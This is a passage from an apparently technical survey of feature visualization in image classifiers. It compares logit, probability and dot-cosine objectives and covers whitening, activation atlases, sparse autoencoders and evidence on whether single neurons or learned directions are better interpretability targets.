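Srinivas and Fleuret also propose a meaning for single logits, treating $e^{z_k}$ as proportional to the joint probability of the image and the class, which is consistent with the softmax formula. Under this interpretation, maximizing a logit finds the most typical image of the class according to a model of images implicit in the classifier. In the first toy classifier, for example, the logit of B is the logarithm of a bell curve centred on 1, up to a constant, so the search finds that centre. They suggest that such images may be of limited use in explaining how a classifier tells classes apart.

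To test their interpretation, they trained an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought this hidden model closer to the real data. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the gradients became more structured and explained the predictions better.

On this reading, the LogSumExp term is the classifier's estimate of $\log p(x)$, up to a constant. A logit would then already include a rough model of natural images, which might explain why maximizing it works better than maximizing the probability when no separate image model is used. Adding a separate image model to a logit would count the image's plausibility twice.

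### Differences between logits

Subtracting one logit from another removes whatever they share. The result also has a simple meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Both toy classifiers give the same value for the difference between the logits of classes $a$ and $b$. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the logit of $a$, −1 with respect to the logit of $b$ and 0 with respect to the others, so its gradient doesn't vanish as the classifier becomes confident. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests raising "impala" while lowering "hartebeest" to study how a network distinguishes the two antelopes, and a difference of logits is the simplest way to write that objective.

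However, the difference between two logits ignores every other class. If the logits of impala, hartebeest and zebra were 5, 0 and 9, the difference between the first two would be 5, but the probability of "impala" would be under 2%. The optimization can also still raise the difference by lowering the second logit alone, which is the same problem Simonyan saw with probabilities. The picture is therefore better evidence about the contrast between the two classes than about either of them.

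To avoid choosing a second class, one can subtract either the highest logit among the other classes or the mean of all the logits. With 1,000 classes, subtracting the mean gives the target logit a weight of 0.999 and every other logit a weight of −0.001, so the result is nearly the plain logit, but without the part that all the logits share.

### What recent papers maximize

Zhu and Cangelosi maximize logits in all four of their networks. Their reason, that a high probability doesn't guarantee a high logit, is much the same as the one Simonyan and colleagues gave in 2013. They don't test the alternatives. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly".

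*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), a mathematical treatment of learning algorithms, notes that no DeepDream examples use softmax with cross-entropy, which it considers the more natural choice. Minimizing cross-entropy for a chosen class is the same as maximizing its log-probability, which *Plug & Play Generative Networks* had already done to generate images, though not for DeepDream.

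In *DAM*, Tan (2024) compared all three objectives directly on a classifier that distinguishes 40 kinds of object, such as airplanes and chairs. The classifier's inputs are point clouds, which are 3D shapes made of separate points, and Tan used a diffusion model to keep the shapes realistic.

| Objective | Shapes classified as intended | Modified Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
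|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.13 | 0.011 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.78 | 0.009 |

Here the Inception Score, which has a minimum of 1, measures how well the shapes represent their classes and how much they vary. Airplanes made with the logit had more stray points, and those made with the probability were malformed. Tan therefore chose the log-probability, even though the classifier failed to recognize more than a third of the resulting shapes. The success rates are puzzling, because the gradient of the probability is never larger than that of the log-probability and should steer the generator less strongly. Differences in how strongly each objective steered the generator may explain part of the result.

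More comparisons come from research on model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training photographs, often of faces, from a trained network. The attacker uses an image generator to maximize the score of one person's class, which is close to class visualization. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) replaced the log-probability with the logit in several existing attacks. (The first author is a different Nguyen from that of the survey.) They measured success by whether a second network, trained on the same private photographs, classified the reconstructed faces as the right person. Switching to the logit raised the success rate from 80.5% to 92.5% in one attack and from 30.6% to 78.5% in an older one.

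This is the clearest evidence for maximizing logits with an image generator, but the logit version also included a penalty, which could account for some of the improvement. An attacker can raise a plain logit just by making all the activations in the last hidden layer larger. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues penalized moving away from typical activations, which they estimated from public photographs.

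Later work on these attacks hasn't settled on the logit. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a method that, to reduce vanishing gradients, replaces cross-entropy with a max-margin objective, which rewards the target's lead over other classes. *MIBench* (2024) tested several objectives on a face classifier and found that Poincaré loss, which is based on distances in a curved space, worked best when the attacker used only the target network. The logit worked best when the attacker also used three other networks trained to imitate the target. It then succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% when the attacker used only the target network. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) still gave cross-entropy and Poincaré loss as its examples of what these attacks optimize.

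## How is an arbitrary direction turned into an objective?

Maximizing a logit in InceptionV1 means maximizing a direction, because each logit is a weighted sum of module 5b's channel averages, plus a constant that doesn't affect the optimized image. A researcher can maximize a weighted sum of channel averages at any layer, with weights from any source.

Let $h_i$ be the activation vector at position $i$, and let $y$ be the target vector. The objective is the dot product $y \cdot h_i$ at one position, or its mean over all $N$ positions:

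$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i y \cdot h_i = \sum_c y_c\, \bar{h}_c$$

where $\bar{h}_c$ is the mean of channel $c$. Lucent offers both versions.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of channel objectives, so the channels don't have to be active at the same position. Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer has two positions. An image with activations (4, 0) at one position and (0, 4) at the other scores 2.8, and so does an image with (2, 2) at both. The first image shows two separate patterns, while the second shows them together. The one-position objective is safer for seeing what the combination looks like because it counts only the activations at a single position.

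### Length and angle

A dot product can be large because the activation points in the target's direction or just because the activation is long. For the target (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, and the activation (2, 0.5) has a dot product of 2. So (3, 4) scores higher on the plain dot-product objective, although most of it is in the second channel, which has weight zero in the target.

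Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so, like the objective in *Probing the Probes*, it measures only the angle between them. The activation (0.01, 0) therefore has a cosine of 1 with the target, even though an image that barely activates the layer is weak evidence of what the layer detects. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give these two failures as the reason for multiplying the measures.

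Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, state the combined objective, often known as dot-cosine. For an activation $h$ and a power $p$, it is

$$(y \cdot h) \left( \frac{y \cdot h}{|y|\,|h|} \right)^{p} = \frac{(y \cdot h)^{p+1}}{(|y|\,|h|)^{p}}$$

For the two activations above and $p = 2$, this gives:

| Activation | Dot product | Cosine | Dot-cosine, $p = 2$ |
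|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.97 | 2 × 0.94 = 1.88 |

The order reverses. At (3, 4) the gradient changes from (1, 0) to about (0.82, −0.35), so the optimization now raises the first channel and lowers the second.

If $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the target, the objective equals $|y|\,|h| \cos^{p+1}\theta$. Doubling the activation's length doubles the score for any $p$, while a higher $p$ reduces the score more when the angle is wrong. An activation 60° away from the target needs twice the length of a perfectly aligned one to match its score when $p = 0$, eight times the length when $p = 2$ and 32 times when $p = 4$. A very high $p$ has the same weakness as cosine alone, because a faint activation at the right angle then scores higher than a strong one that is slightly off.

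Odd powers also give positive scores to activations that point away from the target. The activation (−2, 0) points directly away from it, with a dot product of −2 and a cosine of −1. With $p = 1$ these multiply to 2, the same score as for (2, 0), while $p = 2$ gives −2. Negative dot products can occur when the software reads activations before ReLU or when the target has negative weights. Hamblin and colleagues chose $p = 2$ to keep the sign, and Xplique's *Feature Visualization* page gives 2 as the library's default.

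*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the 2019 method in Lucid, uses $p = 4$ and replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1. With this floor, the objective would keep the sign of the dot product even if $p$ were odd. The floor also helps an optimization that starts badly, because the objective is the dot product multiplied by 0.0001 wherever the cosine is below 0.1. Without the floor, the gradient would be zero when the activation is at right angles to the target, and the search could get stuck there.

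The value that the notebook calls a cosine is actually the cosine multiplied by the target's length and divided by 512, because the code averages over the layer's 512 channels instead of summing and doesn't divide by the target's length. For any target shorter than about 51, this value stays below 0.1 whatever the image, and the objective is a scaled dot product. Anyone reusing the code can check for this by measuring their targets' lengths first.

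### Whitening

Channels also differ in how large their values usually are, and some tend to be active together. Carter and colleagues found that correcting for both, which is called whitening, can improve the pictures, although they wrote that they didn't fully understand why.

The notebook's version starts from a large sample of activation vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. It computes the average product of every pair of channels and inverts the resulting matrix:

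$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j h_j^{\top}, \qquad S = M^{-1}$$

It then uses $Sy$ as the target in place of $y$. Suppose two channels each have a mean square of 1 and a mean product of 0.8, so they are usually active together. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening changes the target (1, 0) to (2.78, −2.22). The new target rewards the first channel and penalizes the second, because an image that activates the first channel but does not activate the second is unusual and therefore distinctive. Whitening changes the target (1, 0.8) to (1, 0), removing the second entry because it was only what one would expect given the first.

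Whitening probably matters most when the target is a real activation vector or an average of several. Such a vector has positive entries for channels that are active on almost any image, and those channels could take up much of the picture if the objective is a plain dot product. Whitening gives more weight to what sets the vector apart. It can also introduce negative weights when every entry in the original target is positive, as in the first example, and this makes the sign problem of odd powers more likely.

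### Activation Atlas

An activation atlas maps the directions that a layer actually uses. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. They arranged the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar high-dimensional vectors close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a picture for each average with the dot-cosine objective. They note that 100,000 vectors are often enough. The notebook uses that many for its layout, with a grid of 20 × 20 cells, and skips cells with ten vectors or fewer.

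The atlas of module 4c has a region where animal heads change into fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Atlases also show how layers differ. Sand and water have separate directions in 4c, both of which support the class "sandbar", while 5b has a direction that combines them.

Carter and colleagues tested predictions based on some of these pictures. A picture in the atlas of module 5b, filtered to the class "great white shark", seemed to show both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the classification changed to the intended class about two times in five. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to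 about one in two. These results show that some of the pictures reveal associations that affect the network's decisions. The success rate doesn't describe the atlas as a whole, because they picked the patches by hand and warn that not every picture leads to one that works.

Averaging can create directions that no photograph produced. For example, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), and a picture of it would combine two things that never occurred together. UMAP reduces the risk by placing similar vectors in the same cell, but different settings can give a different layout, and large cells can hide rare features. The atlas can't show anything missing from the sampled photographs, and because it treats each average as a whole, it doesn't show which simpler directions combined to produce that average.

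### Random vectors, clusters and concepts

The simplest way to get a direction is to draw the weights at random. *Feature Visualization* shows several such pictures that look meaningful, but Olah and colleagues picked them by hand for that reason. They wrote in 2017 that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". (How random directions compare with single neurons is a separate question.)

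Another possible target is the centre of a cluster found by k-means, an algorithm that sorts activation vectors into a chosen number of clusters. Carter and colleagues tried this for their atlas and found the pictures subjectively worse than those made from grid cells. Hamblin and colleagues had better results using photographs instead of generated pictures. They computed 1,000 clusters per layer, ranked ImageNet photographs by their dot-cosine score for a centre, and showed people six high-scoring ones. In early, middle and late layers, people could usually pick out another high-scoring photograph from a set of nine. The two results are compatible because the photographs that score highly for a direction can be similar even if the direction is hard to turn into a good picture.

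Matrix factorization finds directions that can overlap. Olah and Satyanarayan apply it to the activations for one photograph, arranged in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. The algorithm approximates each row as a sum of a few shared vectors, in amounts that vary by position. In this small example, the shared vectors are A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 3):

| Position | Activation | Amount of A | Amount of B |
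|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Feature visualization uses the vectors as targets, and the amounts form a heatmap of where each vector occurs. Unlike k-means, the method can describe the bottom right position as a mixture of both. For module 4a, six groups would replace about 100,000 activations with about 4,200 numbers.

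Olah and Satyanarayan allow no negative numbers in the vectors or the amounts. This fits a layer after ReLU, and in their experience it makes the groups more independent and meaningful, although the groups reproduce the activations less efficiently. Someone studying the network's decision could factorize the contributions to a class score instead of the activations. Either way, the groups have to be computed again for each photograph.

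A researcher can also begin with a concept, such as stripes. In TCAV, the researcher collects photographs with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The classifier's weights are the concept's direction. This direction will relate to the photographs, but it may not isolate stripes. If most of the striped photographs show zebras on grass, the direction may include grass as well, and visualizing it could help reveal this. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, points out that such methods also depend on concepts that someone has defined in advance.

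### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, and the same directions apply to every image. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of numbers, the *latents*, and the decoder uses them to rebuild $h$:

$$z_k = \text{ReLU}(e_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each latent $z_k$ has an encoder vector $e_k$, a constant $b_k$ and a decoder vector $d_k$. The decoder vectors make up the learned dictionary, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimize, up to constant factors,

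$$|h - \hat{h}|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes active latents, so only a few are active for each input. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design to turn each image patch's vector of 768 numbers into 8,192 latents.

Training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a decoder vector and halving its latent, so implementations often fix the length of the decoder vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a limit that is harder to avoid. If two features always occur together in the training data, separating them does not improve the reconstruction, so one latent may represent both.

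The learned dictionary fits the activations better than an arbitrary one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained autoencoders on image networks with autoencoders whose decoder vectors are random. In one layer of DINOv2, the random version had 1,177 of its 6,144 latents active for a typical patch and still left 18.5% of the variance unexplained. The trained version left less unexplained with fewer active latents. This shows that the learned dictionary describes the activations efficiently, but not that each entry has a clear meaning.

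### Encoder or decoder?

For each latent, one can maximize either its activation $z_k$, which uses the encoder vector, or $d_k \cdot h$, which uses the decoder vector $d_k$ as a direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies language models, describes the encoder vector as reading from the network and the decoder vector as writing to it.

The two differ when decoder vectors overlap. Suppose a layer represents two features with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder vector $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ detects the first feature and ignores the second, since $e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. With the encoder's constant set to zero, three objectives for the first feature score two images as follows:

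| Image | Activation | $d_1 \cdot h$ | Dot-cosine with $d_1$, $p = 2$ | Latent $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature at strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second feature at strength 10 | (6, 8) | 6 | 2.16 | 0 |

The plain dot product with the decoder vector is higher for the image without the first feature. The dot-cosine objective and the latent are both higher for the image with it. Whitening would also help. If the two features are equally common and never occur together, whitening $d_1$ gives a multiple of the encoder vector, (1, −0.75).

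The encoder side can also fail when a layer's activations can be negative. For example, the activation (0, −4) gives $z_1 = 3$, although it contains none of the first feature. An optimized image could produce such an activation even if no photograph does. A latent that ReLU has set to zero also has no gradient, but maximizing its value before ReLU avoids this problem.

Researchers often treat the decoder vector as the feature itself. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) considers this more natural because the decoder generates activations. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) trained a standard sparse autoencoder directly on images of handwritten digits and displayed the encoder weights as images. Most looked like faint noise, and the paper concludes that the structure is mainly in the decoder. But noisy-looking weights can still be good detectors, because they also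 help cancel other features.

For feature visualization, the latent's activation seems a better default objective than its decoder vector. People normally rank photographs for a latent by its activation, so the picture and the photographs both show what activates it. The decoder vector is more useful for finding out what happens when a feature is added to a layer.

### Recent uses

Flovik trains sparse autoencoders on a late layer in each of two networks that recognize ten kinds of object, including golf balls, then uses the encoder to generate images and the decoder to change the network. The encoder has no ReLU, and in the convolutional network its input is already averaged over positions, so maximizing a latent is the same as maximizing the direction of its encoder vector over all positions. The objective also penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. For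 the latent most closely tied to golf balls, the optimization turned noise into circles and then into objects with a golf ball's texture.

This is a fairly easy case, since the layer comes just before the classifier and the latent mostly follows one class. A picture made from the golf ball logit might look much the same. Other latents didn't match a single class; one responded to tower shapes in photographs of both churches and old petrol pumps. Without a ReLU, latents can also be strongly negative for a class, and maximizing one of those would show the opposite of what the class contains.

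Flovik tested whether the latents matter by using their decoder vectors to choose which of the classifier's weights to reduce. Suppressing the main church latent brought accuracy on churches close to zero and had little effect on the other classes. Suppressing the tower latent lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches. These results are better evidence for the link between latents and classes than for the pictures, which come from the encoder. The learned directions could differ between training runs, but suppressing a class's main latent had a consistent effect.

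Work from 2026 uses both sides. The study of patient-neuronal images described earlier maximizes latents on the encoder side, and *ADAPT* (2026) does the same for language models, searching for text instead of an image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use the decoder side and don't optimize an image at all. They take a photograph's patch vectors, move them along a latent's decoder vector and convert the result back into an image with a separately trained network. If $z_k$ is the latent's activation for a patch, the change is

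$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, d_k$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 leaves the photograph's vectors unchanged, 0 removes the latent's contribution, and values above 1 exaggerate it. Comparing the images can separate properties that occur in the same place, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is. As with any learned image model, some of the visible detail may come from the network that generates the image.

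Gu and colleagues tested these altered images by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a latent more. For DINOv3 latents on a set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when shown only the latent's top photographs. Adding the altered images raised this to 68.2%, while adding photographs with low activations instead raised it to 73.0%. Using all three gave 74.8%. Across four datasets and two networks, adding the altered images to the top photographs helped in seven of eight cases. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%.

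## Are single neurons more meaningful targets than other directions?

Since any direction can serve as an objective, a researcher needs a reason to start with single channels, which are the axes of activation space. The evidence suggests that single neurons are better targets than directions drawn at random, but that well-chosen directions can show features that no neuron represents on its own. (Papers on this question usually write "neuron" or "unit" for a whole channel.)

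### Experiments with random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference between single neurons and random directions. They took images that the network hadn't trained on, ranked them by the activation of one neuron, and looked at the top few. They then ranked the images by the dot product of the layer's activation vector with a random vector, and looked at the top few again. They tried this on a small network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs. The top digits for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and not in its individual neurons.

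They judged these rows of images by eye and didn't count how many units or directions had a recognizable theme. Looking at the top images is also a lenient test, because images of the same kind tend to have similar activations in a late layer. Suppose a layer has two channels, and its activations are near (4, 1) for photographs of dogs, (1, 4) for cars and (3, 3) for flowers. The random direction (0.8, −0.6) then scores dogs at 2.6, flowers at 0.6 and cars at −1.6, so its top images are all dogs. Nearly half of all directions in this layer put dogs first. A row of similar photographs may therefore show only that the layer gives similar photographs similar activations.

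Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment by eye with a count. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each unit, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They marked the area of each image where the unit exceeds this threshold and compared it with the area of each concept:

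$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the area that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that concept $c$ covers. IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, a concept covers 3,000 and 500 pixels belong to both, the score is 500 / 3,500, or 0.14. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they overlap by about 8%.

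Bau and colleagues then multiplied the 256-channel activation vectors from the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new axis was a random direction in the old space. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions were equally common everywhere. A partial rotation reduced the number less.

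The rotation doesn't remove any information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked whether the later layers could learn to work with rotated activations. After retraining, the network classified 51.7% of scenes correctly with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

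Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In a space with 256 axes, a random direction's typical weight on each channel is about 1/16, so its value mixes small contributions from nearly every channel. The experiment shows that neurons match labelled concepts more often than such mixtures do, but not that they match more often than carefully chosen directions. The number of matches also depends on the list of concepts, since a unit that detects something missing from the list isn't counted.

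In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues say their own experience is broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but at a lower rate than neurons. They show hand-picked examples but give no numbers.

The three findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Szegedy and colleagues showed that random directions can look meaningful, while Bau and colleagues measured how often they match a concept. After the rotation, the layer still had about a fifth as many detectors as before, so anyone who looks through enough random directions will find good examples. Top images can also mislead. In Zhou and colleagues, the image patches that most strongly activated one random direction consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

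### Why ReLU may make the axes special

In a purely linear network the axes would be arbitrary. Suppose one layer computes $h = W_1 x$ and the next computes $W_2 h$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$W_2 h = (W_2 Q^\top)(Q h)$$

A network with the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^\top$ would therefore give the same output for every image, although its neurons would have different values. Its outputs would give no reason to prefer one set of axes to the other.

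ReLU changes this because it acts on each axis separately. It turns the activation (3, −1) into (3, 0). But if one first rotates (3, −1) by 45°, the result is about (2.83, 1.41). Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. Rotating the axes before ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. Axes that a network's design singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*, an idea associated with work by Elhage and colleagues. (The rotation in *Network Dissection* was harmless only because the network could undo it before computing anything else.)

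Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, add a geometric argument for why single neurons might become meaningful. With two neurons, ReLU leaves a point unchanged if both values are positive and moves it to zero if both are negative. It moves every other point onto one of the two axes, where only one neuron is active. With three neurons, there are eight combinations of signs, and three of them leave only one neuron active. A neuron that is often active by itself has to represent the images that activate it alone, so it should be easier to interpret. Consistent with this prediction, neurons that tended to be active with the rest of the layer scored lower on their measure of interpretability.

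A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNet had far fewer detectors when they trained it with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values. They suspected that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. However, batch normalization and the ReLU that follows it both act on each channel separately, so the privileged-basis argument doesn't explain the drop.

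The argument also applies only where a function like ReLU acts on each axis. Vision transformers pass information between layers in a *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. No such function acts on its coordinates, so there is much less reason to expect each coordinate to have its own meaning.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even in a layer with ReLU, some neurons respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 of InceptionV1's module 4e responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to car bodies. Olah and colleagues took such *polysemantic* units as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Such a unit is also an awkward target, because a picture that maximizes it may show only one of the things the unit responds to, or a blend of several.

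A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has axes. The features then can't all be at right angles to one another, and at least some of them have to share neurons. This invented layer represents six features with four channels:

| Feature in the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
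| Fox faces | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car bodies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bricks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Channel 1 behaves like unit 55, activating equally for cats, foxes and cars. None of the other channels has a single meaning either. But the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 2 for cat faces and 1 or 0 for every other feature, so it is a better target for seeing what the layer has learned about cats.

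Sharing channels causes interference, since a fox face also raises the cat direction's score a little. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that this would be a problem for a purely linear network, but that real networks handle it with nonlinearities. In the example, a unit in the next layer could add channels 1 and 2, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. It would output 1 for a cat face and 0 for any of the other five features alone.

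This stops working when several features occur together. An image with a cat face and text activates all four channels equally, and so does an image with a fox face and leaves. No later layer could distinguish the two images. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together, which is also the condition Hamblin and colleagues give for it.

A combination of neurons can also be meaningful without any superposition. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, discusses *compositional* representations, in which independent features together describe an object. If one channel detects red and another detects cars, their sum favours red cars, although each channel has only one meaning. A meaningful combination therefore doesn't by itself show that the individual neurons are polysemantic.

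### Directions from clusters

Klindt and colleagues tested whether directions found by an algorithm are more interpretable than neurons. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most, using LPIPS, a measure that compares how two images activate another trained network. To check whether this approach matches human judgment, they used results from an earlier experiment in which participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. For early layers of a ResNet-50, LPIPS predicted these choices moderately well, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did worse for later layers.

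They therefore made their main comparison in an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet-50 trained on tiny photographs in ten classes. They used k-means with 256 clusters to find new directions, and the top images for these directions were more alike than those for single neurons. This was true for both the better-scoring and the worse-scoring half of the neurons. The k-means directions also beat those from three kinds of matrix factorization and a sparse autoencoder, although the autoencoder's directions beat the neurons too.

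The comparison may favour clusters, however, because k-means groups images with similar activations and LPIPS also measures similarity by comparing activations, though in another network. The human participants had judged only neurons, so there was no direct evidence that people would find the clusters easier to understand. Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters outscored neurons in untrained networks, so at least part of the gap must come from something other than what the network has learned.

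They also put the activations of every pair of neurons in the layer on the same scale and added them. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. The neurons that were hardest to interpret tended to gain the most from the right partner, as one would expect if each carried part of a shared feature. Composition could also explain these gains. The top images for "red" plus "round" should look more alike than those for either one, because fewer things are both.

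With the same method, clusters also did better than single recording sites in monkey visual cortex, including in a dataset with 449 sites and 1,379 images. All these comparisons used existing images rather than optimized ones, which had worked less well for clusters in the activation atlas.

### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1's curve detectors, probably its best-studied neurons, provide more specific evidence against relying on neurons. Each responds to curves in a certain orientation, but earlier researchers had found no neurons for some of the orientations in between. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many latents as channels. She tested the latents on artificial images of curves with many orientations and radii. Some closely matched known neurons,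 while others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Maximizing every channel in turn would therefore miss these detectors.

The autoencoders also split some puzzling neurons into simpler parts. Earlier researchers couldn't categorize neuron 44 of an early layer. It contributed to several latents, including ones for brightness changes in different directions and one for colour contrast. Another neuron, in module 3b, responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

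Neuron 359 of module 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three latents most closely tied to it, two responded to one curve each and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active latents. As the penalty increased, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the directions a researcher finds depend on the autoencoder's settings.

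Gorton looked at images from the whole range of each latent's activation, not just the top ones, which makes her examples more convincing. But she presents them as examples rather than a systematic comparison, so they show that useful directions exist outside the neurons, but not how common they are. For module 3b, she trained the autoencoder on only one of the parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches, and an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss these.

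### Recent tests of sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for learned directions. The researchers studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had units. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents in such an autoencoder scored higher than the original units.

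In a test of the score, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that was more focused on a single thing. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.5% when the two units' scores were very different and fell to 55.7% when they were close.

The comparison with the original units is less convincing than it looks from these numbers. Those units are coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's final output, so the privileged-basis argument gives no reason to expect them to be meaningful. The scoring method also seems to put them at a disadvantage. It weights images by their activations, rescaled so that each unit's lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A latent is zero for most images, so those images get no weight. A coordinate of the residual stream can be positive or negative, and if it ranges from −5 to 5, an image with a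 value of 0 gets a weight of 0.5. Nearly every pair of images then counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images. This could explain why the best original unit scored the same in every layer, and that unit's top images might still have a clear theme.

Experiments with people avoid this problem but can have others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, examined the task behind the human data that Klindt and colleagues used. They replaced the images that strongly activated a neuron with images from the middle of its ranking, which contain little information about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the images that barely activated the neuron to rule out the wrong answer. Earlier scores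 for neurons are therefore probably too high, and by different amounts for different networks.

Colin and colleagues showed participants an optimized picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for a sparse autoencoder latent, then asked them to click where the latent would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. People could evidently learn something about these latents, but the experiment included no neurons for comparison. Participants who described latents in words were most confident about those from DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task. Judging a target by whether its pictures look meaningful can therefore be misleading.

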